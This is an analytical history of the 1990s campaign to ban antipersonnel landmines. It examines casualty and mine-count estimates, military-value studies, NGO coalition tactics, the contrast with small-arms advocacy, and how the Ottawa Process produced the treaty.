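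The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, which was coordinating the campaign for a ban, helped fund the study. The paper concludes that only a total ban would really help, a claim that can't be tested with a household survey. That doesn't discredit the counts, but governments that opposed a ban had reason to judge the conclusion separately from the results.

### Where 24,000 and 100 million came from

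The ICRC estimated that mines killed or injured 24,000 people a year worldwide. Chris Giannou, the medical coordinator of the ICRC's campaign for a ban, described the method in *Antipersonnel landmines* (1997). The ICRC combined statistics from hospitals and limb-fitting workshops in several countries with internal reports, and extrapolated from published epidemiological studies. Giannou considered the figure conservative, but he gave no calculation that a reader could repeat and wrote that the ICRC did not know the total.

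The ICRC also kept a registry of reported mine incidents, which allows a rough check of the estimate of 24,000 casualties a year. The registry recorded 9,384 casualties in more than 40 countries between January 1995 and November 1996, or about 4,900 a year. If the estimate is right, the registry included about one casualty in five. Coupland was certain that it included only a small minority. ICRC hospitals saw fewer than one Afghan victim in ten, and Physicians for Human Rights' *Where We Work* puts civilian injuries in Mozambique at eight times the rate in local records, so multiplying the registry's count by five is believable. Multiplying it by three or eight is also believable, and would give about 15,000 or 39,000 casualties a year.

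Estimates of the number of mines in the ground rested on even less evidence. In April 1993 an ICRC symposium in Montreux, Switzerland, used an estimate of 100 to 200 million in at least 27 countries. The US State Department later put the number at about 84 million in 64 countries, and others quoted 110 million. The United Nations forecast that clearing them all would take 1,100 years and cost $33 billion. Both forecasts appear to be based on the 110 million figure, assuming that 100,000 mines were cleared a year at $300 each, so any error in that figure would carry over to the time and the cost. Andersson and colleagues, who were careful about their own data, repeated both the 110 million and the 1,100 years.

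Giannou attacked this figure in the *British Medical Journal* on 29 November 1997, days before governments signed the treaty in Ottawa. He opened by calling some familiar statements fictions, including that over 100 million mines lay buried in over 70 countries and that most victims were civilians. Nobody knew how many mines there were. He wrote that most victims are soldiers during most conflicts, but nearly all are civilians or people clearing mines once the fighting stops.

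His second point is harder to settle, because the counts covered different periods and defined civilians differently.

| Count | Share of victims classed as civilian |
|---|---|
| ICRC hospital patients, 1990 to early 1994 | 32%, by age and sex alone |
| ICRC registry, January 1995 to November 1996 | 43% |
| Households in Manica and Metuchira, surveyed in March 1994 | 68% |
| ICRC study in Georgia, 1994–95 | 80% |

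War hospitals receive many soldiers, while household surveys miss those living in barracks. In Bosnia, where the war was still going on, more than half the incidents recorded by the four-country survey happened during military activity, which fits Giannou's account. A Cambodian study cited by Coupland fits it badly, because only 27% of injured males had been taking part in military activities even though parts of the country were still at war. The claim that most mine victims were civilians was sound for the years after a war but doubtful for many wars while they were being fought.

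The State Department lowered its estimate to 60–70 million mines in September 1998. An official told reporters that earlier figures had been "best guesses based on very little hands-on knowledge and experience", according to *Disarmament Diplomacy*. Landmine Monitor's *Humanitarian Mine Action* (1999) adopted the lower range and explained that analysts had made new estimates for 12 badly affected countries, worked out how far these fell below the UN's numbers, and used that percentage to correct the total. The new figure was therefore also an extrapolation, though from better evidence.

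| Estimate of mines | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| In the ground worldwide | 80–110 million | 60–70 million |
| In Kuwait after the Gulf War | 7 million | 1.7 million |
| In Egypt | 23 million | about 2 million |
| In government stockpiles | 100 million | over 250 million |

Somebody apparently counted every kind of munition in Egypt as a mine. If the lower figure is right, that mistake alone made up almost a fifth of the supposed world total. The stockpile figure in the last row, from Landmine Monitor (1999), was too low, so not all the errors were exaggerations by campaigners.

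### Were the mines any use?

Defence ministries defended landmines by citing their military value, which casualty figures do not measure. In January 1994 the ICRC brought national military experts together to discuss that value. They agreed unanimously that the mine was a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative. They claimed that their own forces used mines responsibly and that irregular fighters in civil wars had caused the crisis. The ICRC still called for a total ban the next month.

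The ICRC then commissioned a study of the military case for antipersonnel mines, published as *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996). Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier and combat engineer who had advised the United Nations on mine clearance, wrote the main text. Using only open sources, he examined 26 conflicts since 1940 to see whether armies had used the mines as their doctrine required and what the mines had achieved. In February 1996, a group of active and retired officers from eight countries reviewed the work and unanimously endorsed its conclusions, each in a personal capacity.

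Blagden found no conflict in which antipersonnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. Iraq laid an estimated 9 million mines of all kinds in Kuwait, yet an American division that had expected to take 18 hours to break through the Iraqi positions took two. The clearance total was 1.7 million, which suggests that Blagden had also repeated an inflated number. In Korea, Chinese infantry often walked through the minefields and accepted the losses. Minefields also killed the soldiers who laid them and hindered their own side's movements. Armies had rarely marked and mapped them properly, and the officers listed the conditions under which they had, such as a short war between disciplined armies that were able to clear the mines at once. They concluded that the harm to people far outweighed the mines' limited military value.

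The two groups of officers gave the ICRC opposite answers within about two years. The officers in 1994 spoke as national experts. Those in 1996 spoke for themselves, at a meeting whose organiser had already decided to seek a ban. Either setting could have influenced the answers given there.

Blagden also set a high bar, since very few weapons decide a war and armies mostly made more modest claims for mines. In an August 1995 briefing, the US Army maintained that antipersonnel mines saved American soldiers' lives. The experts of 1994 had argued that any substitute would need more resources and risk more casualties. *Mines on the map, and money in the bank* (Grainger and Chaumeau, 1996) quotes a soldier in Cambodia who had laid 30 to 40 mines a day before losing a limb. He said that with mines out, "we can sleep and there is no need to guard." Blagden replied that an unwatched minefield does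 not stop a determined enemy, which is true but doesn't fully answer the soldier's point. Attacks that a minefield discouraged are also hard to count from a history of battles.

The ICRC invited corrections and printed one, from Australia's defence minister, Ian McLachlan. He wrote that Australian forces in Vietnam had scrupulously fenced and recorded their minefields and cleared them before leaving. This answers the criticism of one army but does not contradict the finding that such care was rare.

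Blagden quotes a more telling 1994 study, commissioned by the Pentagon itself. Its analysts judged antipersonnel mines much less useful than antitank mines. They thought antipersonnel mines would be too valuable to give up only under demanding assumptions, chiefly that enemy infantry would get close, leave their vehicles and attack on foot. This supported a narrower case for the mines than their defenders usually made. The ICRC observed that governments had mostly not felt any need to support their claims with facts, and that no military organisation seemed to have studied the question systematically.

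### What the numbers changed

The medical evidence brought doctors and health organisations into a debate in which they had never had a role. Cobey lectured to medical groups, and Physicians for Human Rights persuaded the American Medical Association and dozens of other health bodies to support a ban. Defence ministries were not qualified to dispute what surgeons said about amputations, though they could dismiss their opinions on minefield tactics.

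The ICRC's doctors called mine injuries an epidemic, but that description doesn't by itself lead to a ban. The CDC, the US public health agency, compared the injuries with road deaths and recommended teaching people to recognise mines and avoid minefields. Someone still had to argue that prevention meant getting rid of mines. The study of their usefulness mattered to that argument because, once hospitals had recorded the harm, a government that wanted to keep its mines had to show a benefit large enough to justify it.

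That pressure affected some governments more than others. Governments at the CCW's review conference of 1995–96 had most of the medical evidence from the start, and the officers agreed on their conclusions about the military value of mines two months before the final session in April 1996. The conference still ended without a ban. The figures probably mattered more to governments that were already wavering. By August 1997, retired generals and serving officers from countries including France, Jordan, Canada and Peru had endorsed the ICRC's conclusions, so a minister who favoured a ban could cite military officers as well as surgeons.

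The order of events also suggests that support for a ban did not depend on precise data. The campaign took shape in 1992, the ICRC backed a ban in February 1994, and the UN Secretary-General called for one in July 1995. The four-country survey came out that September. Hospital records and a ratio scaled up from log books had already been enough to build support, and the survey's better data then confirmed the harm. It is hard to show that any government changed its position because of a particular number. Blinding lasers were banned with almost no victims to count, which shows that harm can also be established without casualty statistics.

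The inflated total may have helped the ban, since mines that would take 1,100 years to clear were a strong argument for laying no more. But the true total would have served nearly as well. Giannou's case for the ban didn't depend on a total, because a square kilometre of Angolan farmland is just as useless to a farmer whether it contains 10 mines or 10 million.

### What the errors cost

Clearance teams needed precise locations. When the United Nations first assessed Cambodia in 1992, it asked local people where they thought the mines were, then marked about 1,900 minefields and put 3,700 square kilometres off limits. By July 1996, Grainger and Chaumeau reported, the national clearance agency had checked 898 of these minefields and found no mines in 376. Those 376 covered about 1,000 square kilometres and the mined ones covered 353, so nearly three quarters of the land checked had been safe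 to farm.

Fear of mines can keep people off land as effectively as mines do. Landmine Monitor describes a Mozambican village whose roughly 10,000 inhabitants had all abandoned it. Deminers worked there for three months in 1996 and found four mines. Bad surveys also understated the danger. The American broadcaster PRI (2016) found that some in Mozambique had missed huge stretches of minefield, leading to deaths and injuries that better work would have prevented. The country also declared some areas free of mines and learned, sometimes years later, that they were not.

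Poor data may also have distorted spending decisions. Cameron, Gibson and colleagues cite economic studies that valued the benefits of clearance at as little as 2% of its cost, or 10% in Mozambique, and warn that inadequate data may have biased such results. But clearing roads, schools and water supplies in Cambodia appeared to pay for itself. Planners needed local surveys, rather than a world total, to choose those places first.

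The overestimates also made clearance look hopeless. In the early 1990s officials expected it to take generations, according to RFE/RL (1998), but after the 1998 revision the State Department thought that little more than a decade might be enough. Loose counting also left the campaign open to criticism long after the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *New York Times Gets the Facts Wrong on Land Mines* objected that only 732 of the 8,605 casualties in the campaign's headline figure for 2016 came from antipersonnel mines.

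## What did the NGO coalitions do that governments had not?

The NGO coalitions turned the surgeons' evidence into a single demand, a total ban on antipersonnel mines, and kept a public record of which governments accepted it. Governments had agreed a rule on landmines in the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) but then mostly ignored it. In 1994 every state still treated antipersonnel mines as legal weapons, and by 1995 only 52 states had ratified the CCW, according to Rutherford (2000) in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*.

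There is good evidence that the NGO coalition's work put mines on the international agenda. It is harder to show that this work caused the treaty banning them, and a similar coalition working on small arms won no comparable ban.

### Who joined, and who did what

In October 1991 Bobby Mueller of the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation (VVAF) and Thomas Gebauer of the German aid group Medico International decided to bring together the groups already working on mines. A year later six organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). None of the six specialised in arms control (Brem and Rutherford 2001, *Walking Together or Divided Agenda?*). VVAF, Medico and the French group Handicap International worked in physical rehabilitation, and the British Mines Advisory Group cleared mines. Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights brought legal and medical expertise.

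Between 40 and 70 groups came to the campaign's first conference, in London in May 1993. More than 350 came to Phnom Penh two years later. By March 1999 the campaign claimed over 1,300 members in more than 80 countries, though that total doesn't show how active they were.

The members supplied most of what the campaign needed. Human Rights Watch contributed funding and access to decision-makers, according to Rosert and Sauer, and the coordinator, Jody Williams, came from VVAF. National campaigns held conferences in their own countries and used them to recruit more groups. Deminers and limb-fitters could describe the damage first-hand, and lawyers drafted the case against the weapon. Survivors spoke at conferences and hearings, and the treaty included a duty to help mine victims, which earlier treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had lacked.

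The Red Cross worked alongside the campaign. It kept up its discreet talks with governments but also took part in a public advocacy campaign for the first time in its history.

Many of the same organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, started the Cluster Munition Coalition in The Hague in November 2003. It copied the landmine campaign's structure, and the two merged in 2011. Such coalitions typically combine aid groups with lobbying groups, according to *Reversing the Gun Sights Revisited* (2015), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. This let aid workers reach ministers through the lobbyists, who could call on them as witnesses.

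### Getting mines onto the agenda

Rutherford writes that the campaign had to convince governments that mines were an important problem and change how they saw that problem. Shocking statistics and survivors' stories did much to get governments' attention. Changing their view meant shifting the discussion from the military usefulness of mines to the harm they did to civilians, a subject on which doctors, refugee groups and religious organisations had standing to speak.

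For this reason the campaign's leaders never denied that mines were useful in some situations, but argued that the usefulness was too small to justify the harm. Governments that favoured a ban also avoided debating battlefield value, because they feared such a debate would push the issue back into forums where any state could block a decision.

In the United States the campaign worked through Senator Patrick Leahy, who had met children disabled by mines in Central America. VVAF and Human Rights Watch encouraged the Senate to pass his 1992 amendment stopping mine exports, and in 1993 the Senate voted 100 to 0 to extend it for three years. At a hearing in May 1994, Leahy said he did not know whether the hearing would be happening without Mueller's constant pushing.

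Some NGO efforts influenced governments they were not aimed at. In April 1996 VVAF sponsored a full-page letter to President Clinton in *The New York Times*, signed by 15 retired military leaders who supported a ban, including Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander in the 1991 Gulf War. Clinton never signed the treaty. But South Africa's defence minister, Joe Modise, told Rutherford that Schwarzkopf's support had greatly influenced his government's decision to ban mines in February 1997. Few statements link an NGO's action to a government's decision so directly. Modise's government also had other reasons, since many South African campaigners had been its allies in the struggle against apartheid.

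The British case is more ambiguous. Diana, Princess of Wales, visited Angola in January 1997 as a guest of the British Red Cross and the Halo Trust, a demining charity, and called for a ban. A member of the Conservative government called her a "loose cannon". Britain came to support a ban within months, but by then Labour had taken office after promising one in its election campaign. Labour at first reserved the right to use mines in exceptional circumstances, and the publicity may have mattered most in persuading it to drop that reservation.

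Rutherford, a mine survivor who co-founded the Landmine Survivors Network and testified at Leahy's hearing, is not a neutral observer. He still concedes that any claim that states signed because NGOs had set the agenda is hypothetical.

Public support did not always lead governments to sign either. In 1996, Gallup International asked people in 21 countries whether they wanted their country to sign a ban. Support was 83% in Russia, 82% in India and 60% in the United States, but none of the three governments signed.

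### Why the choice of gatekeepers matters

Many activists raise alarms about weapons, but few of their causes become international campaigns. Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, argues that the best-connected organisations in a field largely decide which ones do. For weapons, these are chiefly Human Rights Watch and the ICRC. She compares landmines and blinding lasers, which they took up, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which had no serious campaign at the time.

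The landmine campaign fits this argument. In January 1991 the Women's Commission for Refugee Women and Children told the US Senate about landmine survivors in camps on the Cambodian border and called for a ban. The international campaign began 21 months later, and its founders included Human Rights Watch, a much larger group.

Autonomous weapons were a better test, because the decisive events came after Carpenter's article. A small group of experts had raised concerns since 2004 but had won almost no support from other advocacy groups, according to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012, and an international campaign began in April 2013.

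Gatekeepers may also prefer causes they expect to win. If so, their support is partly a sign that a ban was already achievable, and comparing adopted with neglected weapons overstates the gatekeepers' power. Their support also doesn't guarantee success, since Human Rights Watch and the ICRC both worked on small arms without securing a ban. Carpenter's argument is more convincing about neglected weapons. According to Duck of Minerva, causes that no major organisation adopts seldom become prominent. It gives depleted uranium and fuel-air explosives as examples of weapons that receive less attention.

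### Attaching a ban to law that states already accepted

The campaign argued that existing law already implied the ban. Richard Price, a political scientist who studied the campaign in 1998, called this grafting. Activists attach a new demand to a principle governments have already accepted, so that rejecting the demand looks like rejecting the principle.

The main principle was proportionality. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Rutherford sets out two arguments that mines break this rule. The first is that the combined harm from all mines exceeds their benefit. The second is that an officer who lays a mine cannot make the required judgement, because nobody knows who will be nearby when it explodes, perhaps years later.

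The argument about all mines relied on a broad reading of the law, since lawyers usually judge proportionality one attack at a time. The argument about delay was stronger because delay sets mines apart from most weapons.

The campaign also argued that mines were indiscriminate. In 1997 Robert Sherman of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied, fairly, that no shell, bomb or missile can tell a child from a soldier either. But he acknowledged that mines remain after a war and cause many civilian casualties. Opponents who accepted the humanitarian problem had to explain why they rejected the proposed solution.

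Campaigners claimed that mines had killed and maimed more people than nuclear, chemical and biological weapons combined. The comparison linked mines to weapons that already carried a strong stigma, but it had no legal force, since a weapon can cause many casualties without being unlawful.

### Lists of good and bad governments

At the CCW review conference of 1995–96, the campaign published lists of where governments stood on a ban, including a "good guy" list that went to the press. The lists embarrassed governments that resisted a ban and gave credit to those that supported one. Diplomats could no longer express sympathy for victims in speeches and oppose a ban in negotiations without being noticed.

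Scholars usually credit NGOs with persuading middle powers, as Petrova notes in *Status-Seeking and Non-Hegemonic Normative Development*. She later gives more weight to governments' own ambitions in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova, 2019). She argues that the first governments to support a ban wanted to be seen as leaders, and that praise rewarded them for it. In her view, this mattered more at that stage than the usual explanations, which are that states copy each other and want to avoid shame.

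The lists delivered praise and blame at once, so they can't show which did more. The timing somewhat supports Petrova. The number of smaller states supporting the ban grew from a handful to more than a hundred in about three years, while the United States, the main target of blame, moved far more slowly. Bower, in *Entrapping Gulliver*, traces how campaigners and American politicians used the gap between official words and actions to extract gradual concessions. The Obama administration did not announce until 2014 that it would adopt almost all of the ban. Blame can therefore work, but the United States took nearly two decades longer than the smaller states and had much more at stake.

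### Does it help when great powers object?

Petrova also argues that a norm can take off *because* great powers oppose it. Scholars generally assume that new norms spread either with the backing of great powers or in spite of their opposition. But when great powers refuse to act, smaller states have a chance to lead. Two of the campaign's leaders say the media also liked the story of small groups taking on powerful armies.

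The appendix to Petrova's article gives monthly counts of the ban's supporters, taken from the campaign's lists, which allow a rough test of whether opposition drives support. If it does, the counts should rise faster when the great powers are visibly blocking a ban.

| Date | Governments supporting a mine ban | Gain per month since previous row | Events in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1994 | 4 | – | – |
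| January 1995 | 11 | 1.4 | Clinton calls at the UN for the eventual elimination of mines |
| October 1995 | 21 | 1.1 | CCW review opens in Vienna and fails to agree on mines |
| March 1996 | 26 | 1.0 | Talks continue |
| April 1996 | 34 | 8 | Final CCW session opens; Canada plans a separate meeting |
| October 1996 | 50 | 2.7 | Canada hosts the meeting |

The jump in supporters in April 1996 fits the claim. There were 29 on 22 April, when the final session opened and Canada let it be known that it would hold its own meeting, and 34 by the time Canada formally announced the meeting.

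The rest of the table fits less well. The early rise coincided with American encouragement, and there was no surge after the failure in Vienna. Opposition seems to have helped mainly once another route was available and a government was willing to lead. The October 1996 figure also slightly exaggerates the trend because it counts full participants in Canada's conference, while the earlier rows count statements and policies.

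Cluster munitions are a second case. By September 2006, almost three years after the coalition's launch, only eight states had shown support for an international agreement. The number reached 30 during ten days of a CCW conference that November, just before Norway announced its own process. This supports Petrova more clearly, because the increase came before Norway's process was available as an alternative. But some of the 30 had asked only for negotiations, possibly within the CCW, which is easier than supporting a ban. Governments also tend to announce positions at conferences, so the number would probably have risen regardless of who was blocking.

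Great powers can help a ban at least as much by supporting it as by opposing it, as the American change of sides on blinding lasers suggests. Their opposition may make smaller states more willing to lead the effort for a ban, but it cannot make those states want one if they want to keep the weapon too.

### Why the same approach failed on small arms

On 11 May 1999, ten weeks after the landmine treaty entered into force, campaigners launched the International Action Network on Small Arms (IANSA). They hoped to repeat the landmine success with rifles, pistols and other weapons that one or two people can carry. NGOs had worked out a proposed convention during the landmine signing ceremony in December 1997. Human Rights Watch took part. The governments that supported action included Canada, Norway, Belgium, Switzerland and South Africa, and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan also backed it.

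The result for small arms was much weaker. A UN conference in July 2001 adopted a programme of action that was not legally binding. Later treaties regulated trafficking and international arms transfers, but none banned small arms.

| | Landmines | Small arms |
|---|---|---|
| Main demand | Total ban, "no exceptions" | Many separate controls |
| Accepted uses | Some military uses | Policing, national defence, hunting and sport |
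| Core NGOs | Rehabilitation, demining and human rights groups | Five of nine in arms control or security research |
| Opponents | Major powers | Major powers, producers, exporters and gun lobbies |
| Main forum | Talks outside the UN | UN conference and expert groups |

The most important difference was that hardly any government could give up small arms, because soldiers and police carry them everywhere. The campaign objected to the spread and misuse of small arms rather than to the weapons themselves. The 33 NGOs that met in Toronto in August 1998 concluded that they needed a network of campaigns rather than a single one.

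That made it hard to use the methods that had worked for mines. Campaigners can list governments as good or bad only when the question has a yes-or-no answer. Brem and Rutherford report that on small arms, Mali promoted a regional moratorium, Switzerland worked on marking weapons, and Japan wanted a study of ammunition. A government could lead on one measure and obstruct another. Campaigners also could not easily argue that existing law implied a ban, because a rifle can be aimed at a soldier and becomes harmless when its owner puts it down.

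The UN also wanted to regain control after the landmine talks had bypassed it. At the first preparatory meeting for the 2001 conference, governments could not agree on a date or place. They later let NGOs attend open sessions, but the real bargaining was likely to happen in private. A better forum might have produced stronger rules on trade or marking, but hardly a ban, since even the friendliest governments did not want one.

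The small arms network never asked for the same thing, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. It does show that a broad coalition, a gatekeeper and sympathetic middle powers are not enough. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, reaches a compatible preliminary conclusion that success depends on uncertainty about policy and room to redefine the issue, as well as on resources and partnerships. Policy on mines was much more uncertain than policy on small arms, and the issue was much easier to redefine.

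### Would a landmine ban have come anyway?

Sceptics can point to three other causes of the landmine ban: the end of the Cold War, the limited value of mines, and early steps by governments.

The end of the Cold War helped. Aid workers reached mined areas that had been closed to them, and American allies were freer to disagree with Washington. A Canadian diplomat, Mark Gwozdecky, recalled that there was little else on the arms control agenda, so negotiators had few distractions. But the end of the Cold War does not explain why governments turned to mines in particular. Despite the same political change, treaty negotiations on cluster munitions did not begin until 2007.

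The limited military value of mines better explains which states signed. By March 1999, 12 of 17 states in the Middle East and North Africa and 21 of 35 in Asia and the Pacific had stayed out of the treaty, compared with two of 35 in the Americas. States with tense borders were more likely to want mines, as the sceptics would expect. Rutherford replies that eight of the twelve largest producers and exporters signed, so some signatories did have something to give up. But a producer such as Belgium or Italy could stop making mines without much fear of invasion.

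Low military value does not easily explain the timing of the ban. In 1994, military experts told the ICRC that there was no viable alternative to mines. Mines did not suddenly become less useful by 1997, but governments quickly became more willing to discuss their military value.

The early government steps are the hardest to separate from the campaign. Congress stopped American mine exports in October 1992, the month the ICBL was launched, so the coalition as a whole can't take credit, though two of its founding members had pressed for the measure. Belgium passed the first national ban in March 1995, when the campaign was well under way. These steps gave campaigners examples to show other governments, but export moratoriums or national laws could have spread without leading to a treaty.

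Without the coalition, governments would probably have agreed only to technical rules that left armies free to keep using mines. The best guide is the amended CCW protocol they adopted by consensus in May 1996. It outlawed mines that detectors could not find, after a delay of up to nine years, and restricted mines that did not destroy themselves. Even that may overstate what governments would have done alone, because campaigners were already pressing them. The end of the Cold War and the mines' modest value made a ban possible, and the coalition gave willing governments a reason to refuse the weaker deal.

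## How did the landmine talks produce a treaty in 14 months after leaving the consensus forum?

On 5 October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return before the end of 1997 and sign a ban on antipersonnel mines. Negotiators finished the text in less than a year, and 122 governments signed it fourteen months after his invitation.

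The talks moved quickly because governments had to endorse a ban before they could negotiate it, and because no single government could veto the text. The endorsement requirement probably mattered more. It also meant that Russia, China and India had no vote on the treaty.

### The weak deal of May 1996

The CCW's parties had spent more than two years revising their 1980 protocol on mines. Their review conference opened in Vienna in September 1995. In October the parties added two sessions to finish the work on mines, according to the United Nations' *Final Report of the Review Conference*. The conference ended in Geneva on 3 May 1996 with a text known as Amended Protocol II.

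The protocol set conditions for using mines. The United Nations' *Further Restrictions on Anti-Personnel Land-Mines Adopted by Review Conference on Injurious Weapons* (1996) lists the main ones. Every mine made after 1 January 1997 had to contain at least eight grams of iron, or the equivalent, so that a detector could find it. At least 90% of mines scattered from a distance had to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a back-up had to leave no more than one in 1,000 working after 120 days. If an army scattered 1,000 mines that met these standards, up to 100 could still be dangerous after 30 days and one after 120 days.

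Mines laid by other means had to meet the same standard unless they were inside marked and protected minefields, where armies could go on using mines that lasted for decades. A government that couldn't comply at once could delay meeting the requirements for its older mines for up to nine years.

The protocol improved on the 1980 text by covering civil wars, where much of the harm occurred, and by prohibiting the transfer of mines it outlawed. But it had no system for checking whether armies obeyed.

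The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 14th Meeting* (1996) shows that few delegations were satisfied. Even the United States, which wanted to keep self-destructing mines, thought nine years was too long and regretted that there was no way to investigate violations. The ICRC called the limits "woefully inadequate" and objected that, for the first time, a humanitarian treaty had promoted new models of an indiscriminate weapon instead of prohibiting it. India complained that the rules legitimised "smart" mines.

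Australia's delegate explained that a few states had made the long phase-in a condition of agreement. Ireland's delegate said her government had accepted the text as the most that consensus allowed. If she was right, more talks under the same rule would not have produced much more. By then 34 governments favoured a total ban, but according to Wurst in *Closing In on a Landmine Ban*, only four had backed language calling for one during the conference. Delegates had little reason to spend effort on a proposal that any opponent could block.

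### Forum shopping

Forum shopping means choosing, leaving or creating a negotiating forum to get rules that favour the outcome one wants. In 1996 a government unhappy with the CCW could do this in several ways.

A government that wanted a landmine ban could choose another existing body. It could try to persuade the CCW's parties to decide by vote instead of consensus, but governments that valued their veto had no reason to give it up. It could leave the talks, but that alone would achieve nothing. Or it could create a new forum and write the rules.

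Canada and its partners created a new forum without formally leaving the old one. Ireland and the Philippines, which helped lead the new talks, had also ratified Amended Protocol II by September 1997.

The major powers also sought a forum that suited them. The White House's *PDD 54*, a presidential directive, called the Conference on Disarmament the "most practical alternative" for reaching a worldwide ban. This Geneva body then had 61 members and had negotiated the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests. It also worked by consensus, which Kamnerdrat (2026), in *From Landmines to Algorithms*, gives as the reason the United States, France and Britain preferred it.

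Washington's better argument was that a treaty negotiated in the conference would take longer but would bind the main producers and exporters. In July 1997 Ralph Earle, a senior US arms control official, said that more than half of the conference's members had not endorsed the Ottawa Process. By his estimate, those countries accounted for half or more of the world's population and of its past activity with mines. Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, argued that a treaty without the main producers and exporters would be "senseless".

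The membership was indeed more relevant, at least for production, though Wurst notes that few of the most heavily mined countries belonged. But the conference could not begin work, because some members did not want to discuss a mine ban at all and others, including Mexico, wanted nuclear disarmament to come first. In June 1997 it appointed an Australian diplomat to consult on whether talks might be possible, and the Syrian delegate had to leave the room so that the others could reach consensus on the appointment.

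The deadlock in the Conference on Disarmament suited Canada. In *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, Velin (1997) reports that Canada publicly supported holding landmine talks there but avoided proposing a date. Sources close to the Canadian government told her that it wanted no such talks until the Ottawa text was finished. Both sides therefore used one forum to protect their position in another. The conference never produced a landmine treaty.

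### From Ottawa to Oslo

Canada had called the October 1996 conference to plan a strategy for governments that favoured a ban, but Axworthy went further in his closing speech. The leaders of the ICRC, the United Nations and the NGO campaign supported him at once, but he had not warned the governments in the room. According to UNODA's anniversary volume, even some governments that favoured a ban felt shut out. At the signing, Axworthy confessed to "being unsure of the results" when he issued the challenge, according to the Acronym Institute.

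The deadline was deliberate. In November 1996, the Canadian parliament heard that it would maintain the momentum behind a ban and focus that momentum on building political will (openparliament.ca, 1996). The deadline also gave each later meeting a fixed task.

| Date | Place | Governments present | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 October 1996 | Ottawa | 50 participants, 24 observers | Declaration of support; Axworthy's deadline |
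| 12–14 February 1997 | Vienna | 111 | Comments on the first draft |
| 24–25 April 1997 | Bonn | 121 | Verification |
| 24–27 June 1997 | Brussels | 156 | 97 governments endorse a declaration and forward the third draft |
| 1–18 September 1997 | Oslo | 90 participants, 32 observers | Negotiation and adoption |
| 3–4 December 1997 | Ottawa | 122 signatories | Signing |

*An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998), written by two members of the ICRC's delegation at Oslo, describes how the text developed. Within weeks of Axworthy's speech, Austria circulated a draft modelled partly on the CCW negotiations and partly on the 1992 treaty banning chemical weapons. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted 155 to none, with ten abstentions, to urge governments to negotiate a ban as soon as possible. The resolution, which the United States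 had proposed, named no forum.

Austria then revised its draft after hearing other governments' comments, so delegates did not have to write a text in committee. Successive versions made the ban stricter but gave governments more time to carry it out.

| Provision | First draft, late 1996 | Second draft, March 1997 | Adopted text, September 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines covered | Those "primarily designed" to be set off by a person | "Primarily" removed | "Primarily" removed |
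| Time to destroy stockpiles | One year, with a possible one-year deferral | Three years | Four years |
| Time to clear mines in the ground | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Ten years for minefields; no deadline elsewhere | Ten years everywhere, with renewable extensions of up to ten |

Changing the clearance deadline brought in countries that could not have met the original one. Removing "primarily" also required a concession. To reassure armies that they could keep their antitank mines, Austria added an exemption for antivehicle mines fitted with anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tampers with the mine.

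Verification caused the longest dispute. Germany wanted inspections similar to those in arms control treaties. Mexico at first opposed any verification, arguing that the treaty belonged to humanitarian law and that inspections would be impractical. The ICRC favoured independent investigation of reported use but urged governments not to let the question delay the ban. The governments settled on annual reports by each state and fact-finding missions that a majority of the parties could authorise.

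One negotiator told Wurst that a looser system might be enough because a few hundred hidden mines would hardly change the humanitarian situation, whereas a single secret nuclear test could undermine a test ban. The looser system helped keep the treaty short. The draft before the Oslo conference would have fitted on fewer than ten pages, compared with 172 for the chemical weapons treaty. Governments could hardly have worked so fast on a weapon for which a little cheating would be disastrous.

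### The core group

A small group of governments ran the process between meetings. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention website lists the members as Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. Velin adds that Colombia had joined by early 1997.

Several governments divided the work. Austria wrote the drafts and hosted the Vienna meeting, Germany hosted the talks on verification, Belgium and Norway hosted later stages, and Canada organised the signing. Jacob Selebi, a South African ambassador, chaired the Oslo conference and finished before the three weeks were up. Maslen and Herby give him much of the credit for its success.

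The group also recruited supporters. Human Rights Watch (2011) distinguishes the few meetings that developed the text from the many others that built political will. South Africa renounced mines a week before a February 1997 conference in Mozambique, where most African governments endorsed a ban. Canada's embassy in Australia encouraged local campaigners to lobby the Australian government, whose defence and foreign ministries opposed a ban. At least four governments, including Austria and Canada, had an NGO representative in their delegations at Oslo.

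It is harder to say how much the group depended on the NGO campaign. Short (1998), in *A New Model for Arms Control*, notes that the campaign was not invited to the group's first meetings, although some NGOs had asked for them to be held. She takes this as a sign that governments might have had the will to act without NGOs in the negotiations. That inference seems fair for the drafting of the treaty, but NGOs had already been pressing many of these governments for years, so the meetings can't show that the will arose independently.

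### How one objector loses the power to block

At the end of the Brussels meeting, Norway announced the rules for the Oslo conference. Only governments that had endorsed the Brussels Declaration, which called for a comprehensive ban and a signing by the end of 1997, could participate fully and vote. Everyone else could attend as an observer. If the participants failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide.

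Suppose that all 90 full participants vote on a text. Two-thirds of 90 is 60.

| Governments objecting | Result under consensus | Result under a two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocked | Adopted, 89 to 1 |
| 30 | Blocked | Adopted, 60 to 30 |
| 31 | Blocked | Blocked, 59 to 31 |

Under consensus, a single objector can demand a concession from the other 89 states in return for letting the text through, but under the two-thirds rule it needs 30 allies to block it.

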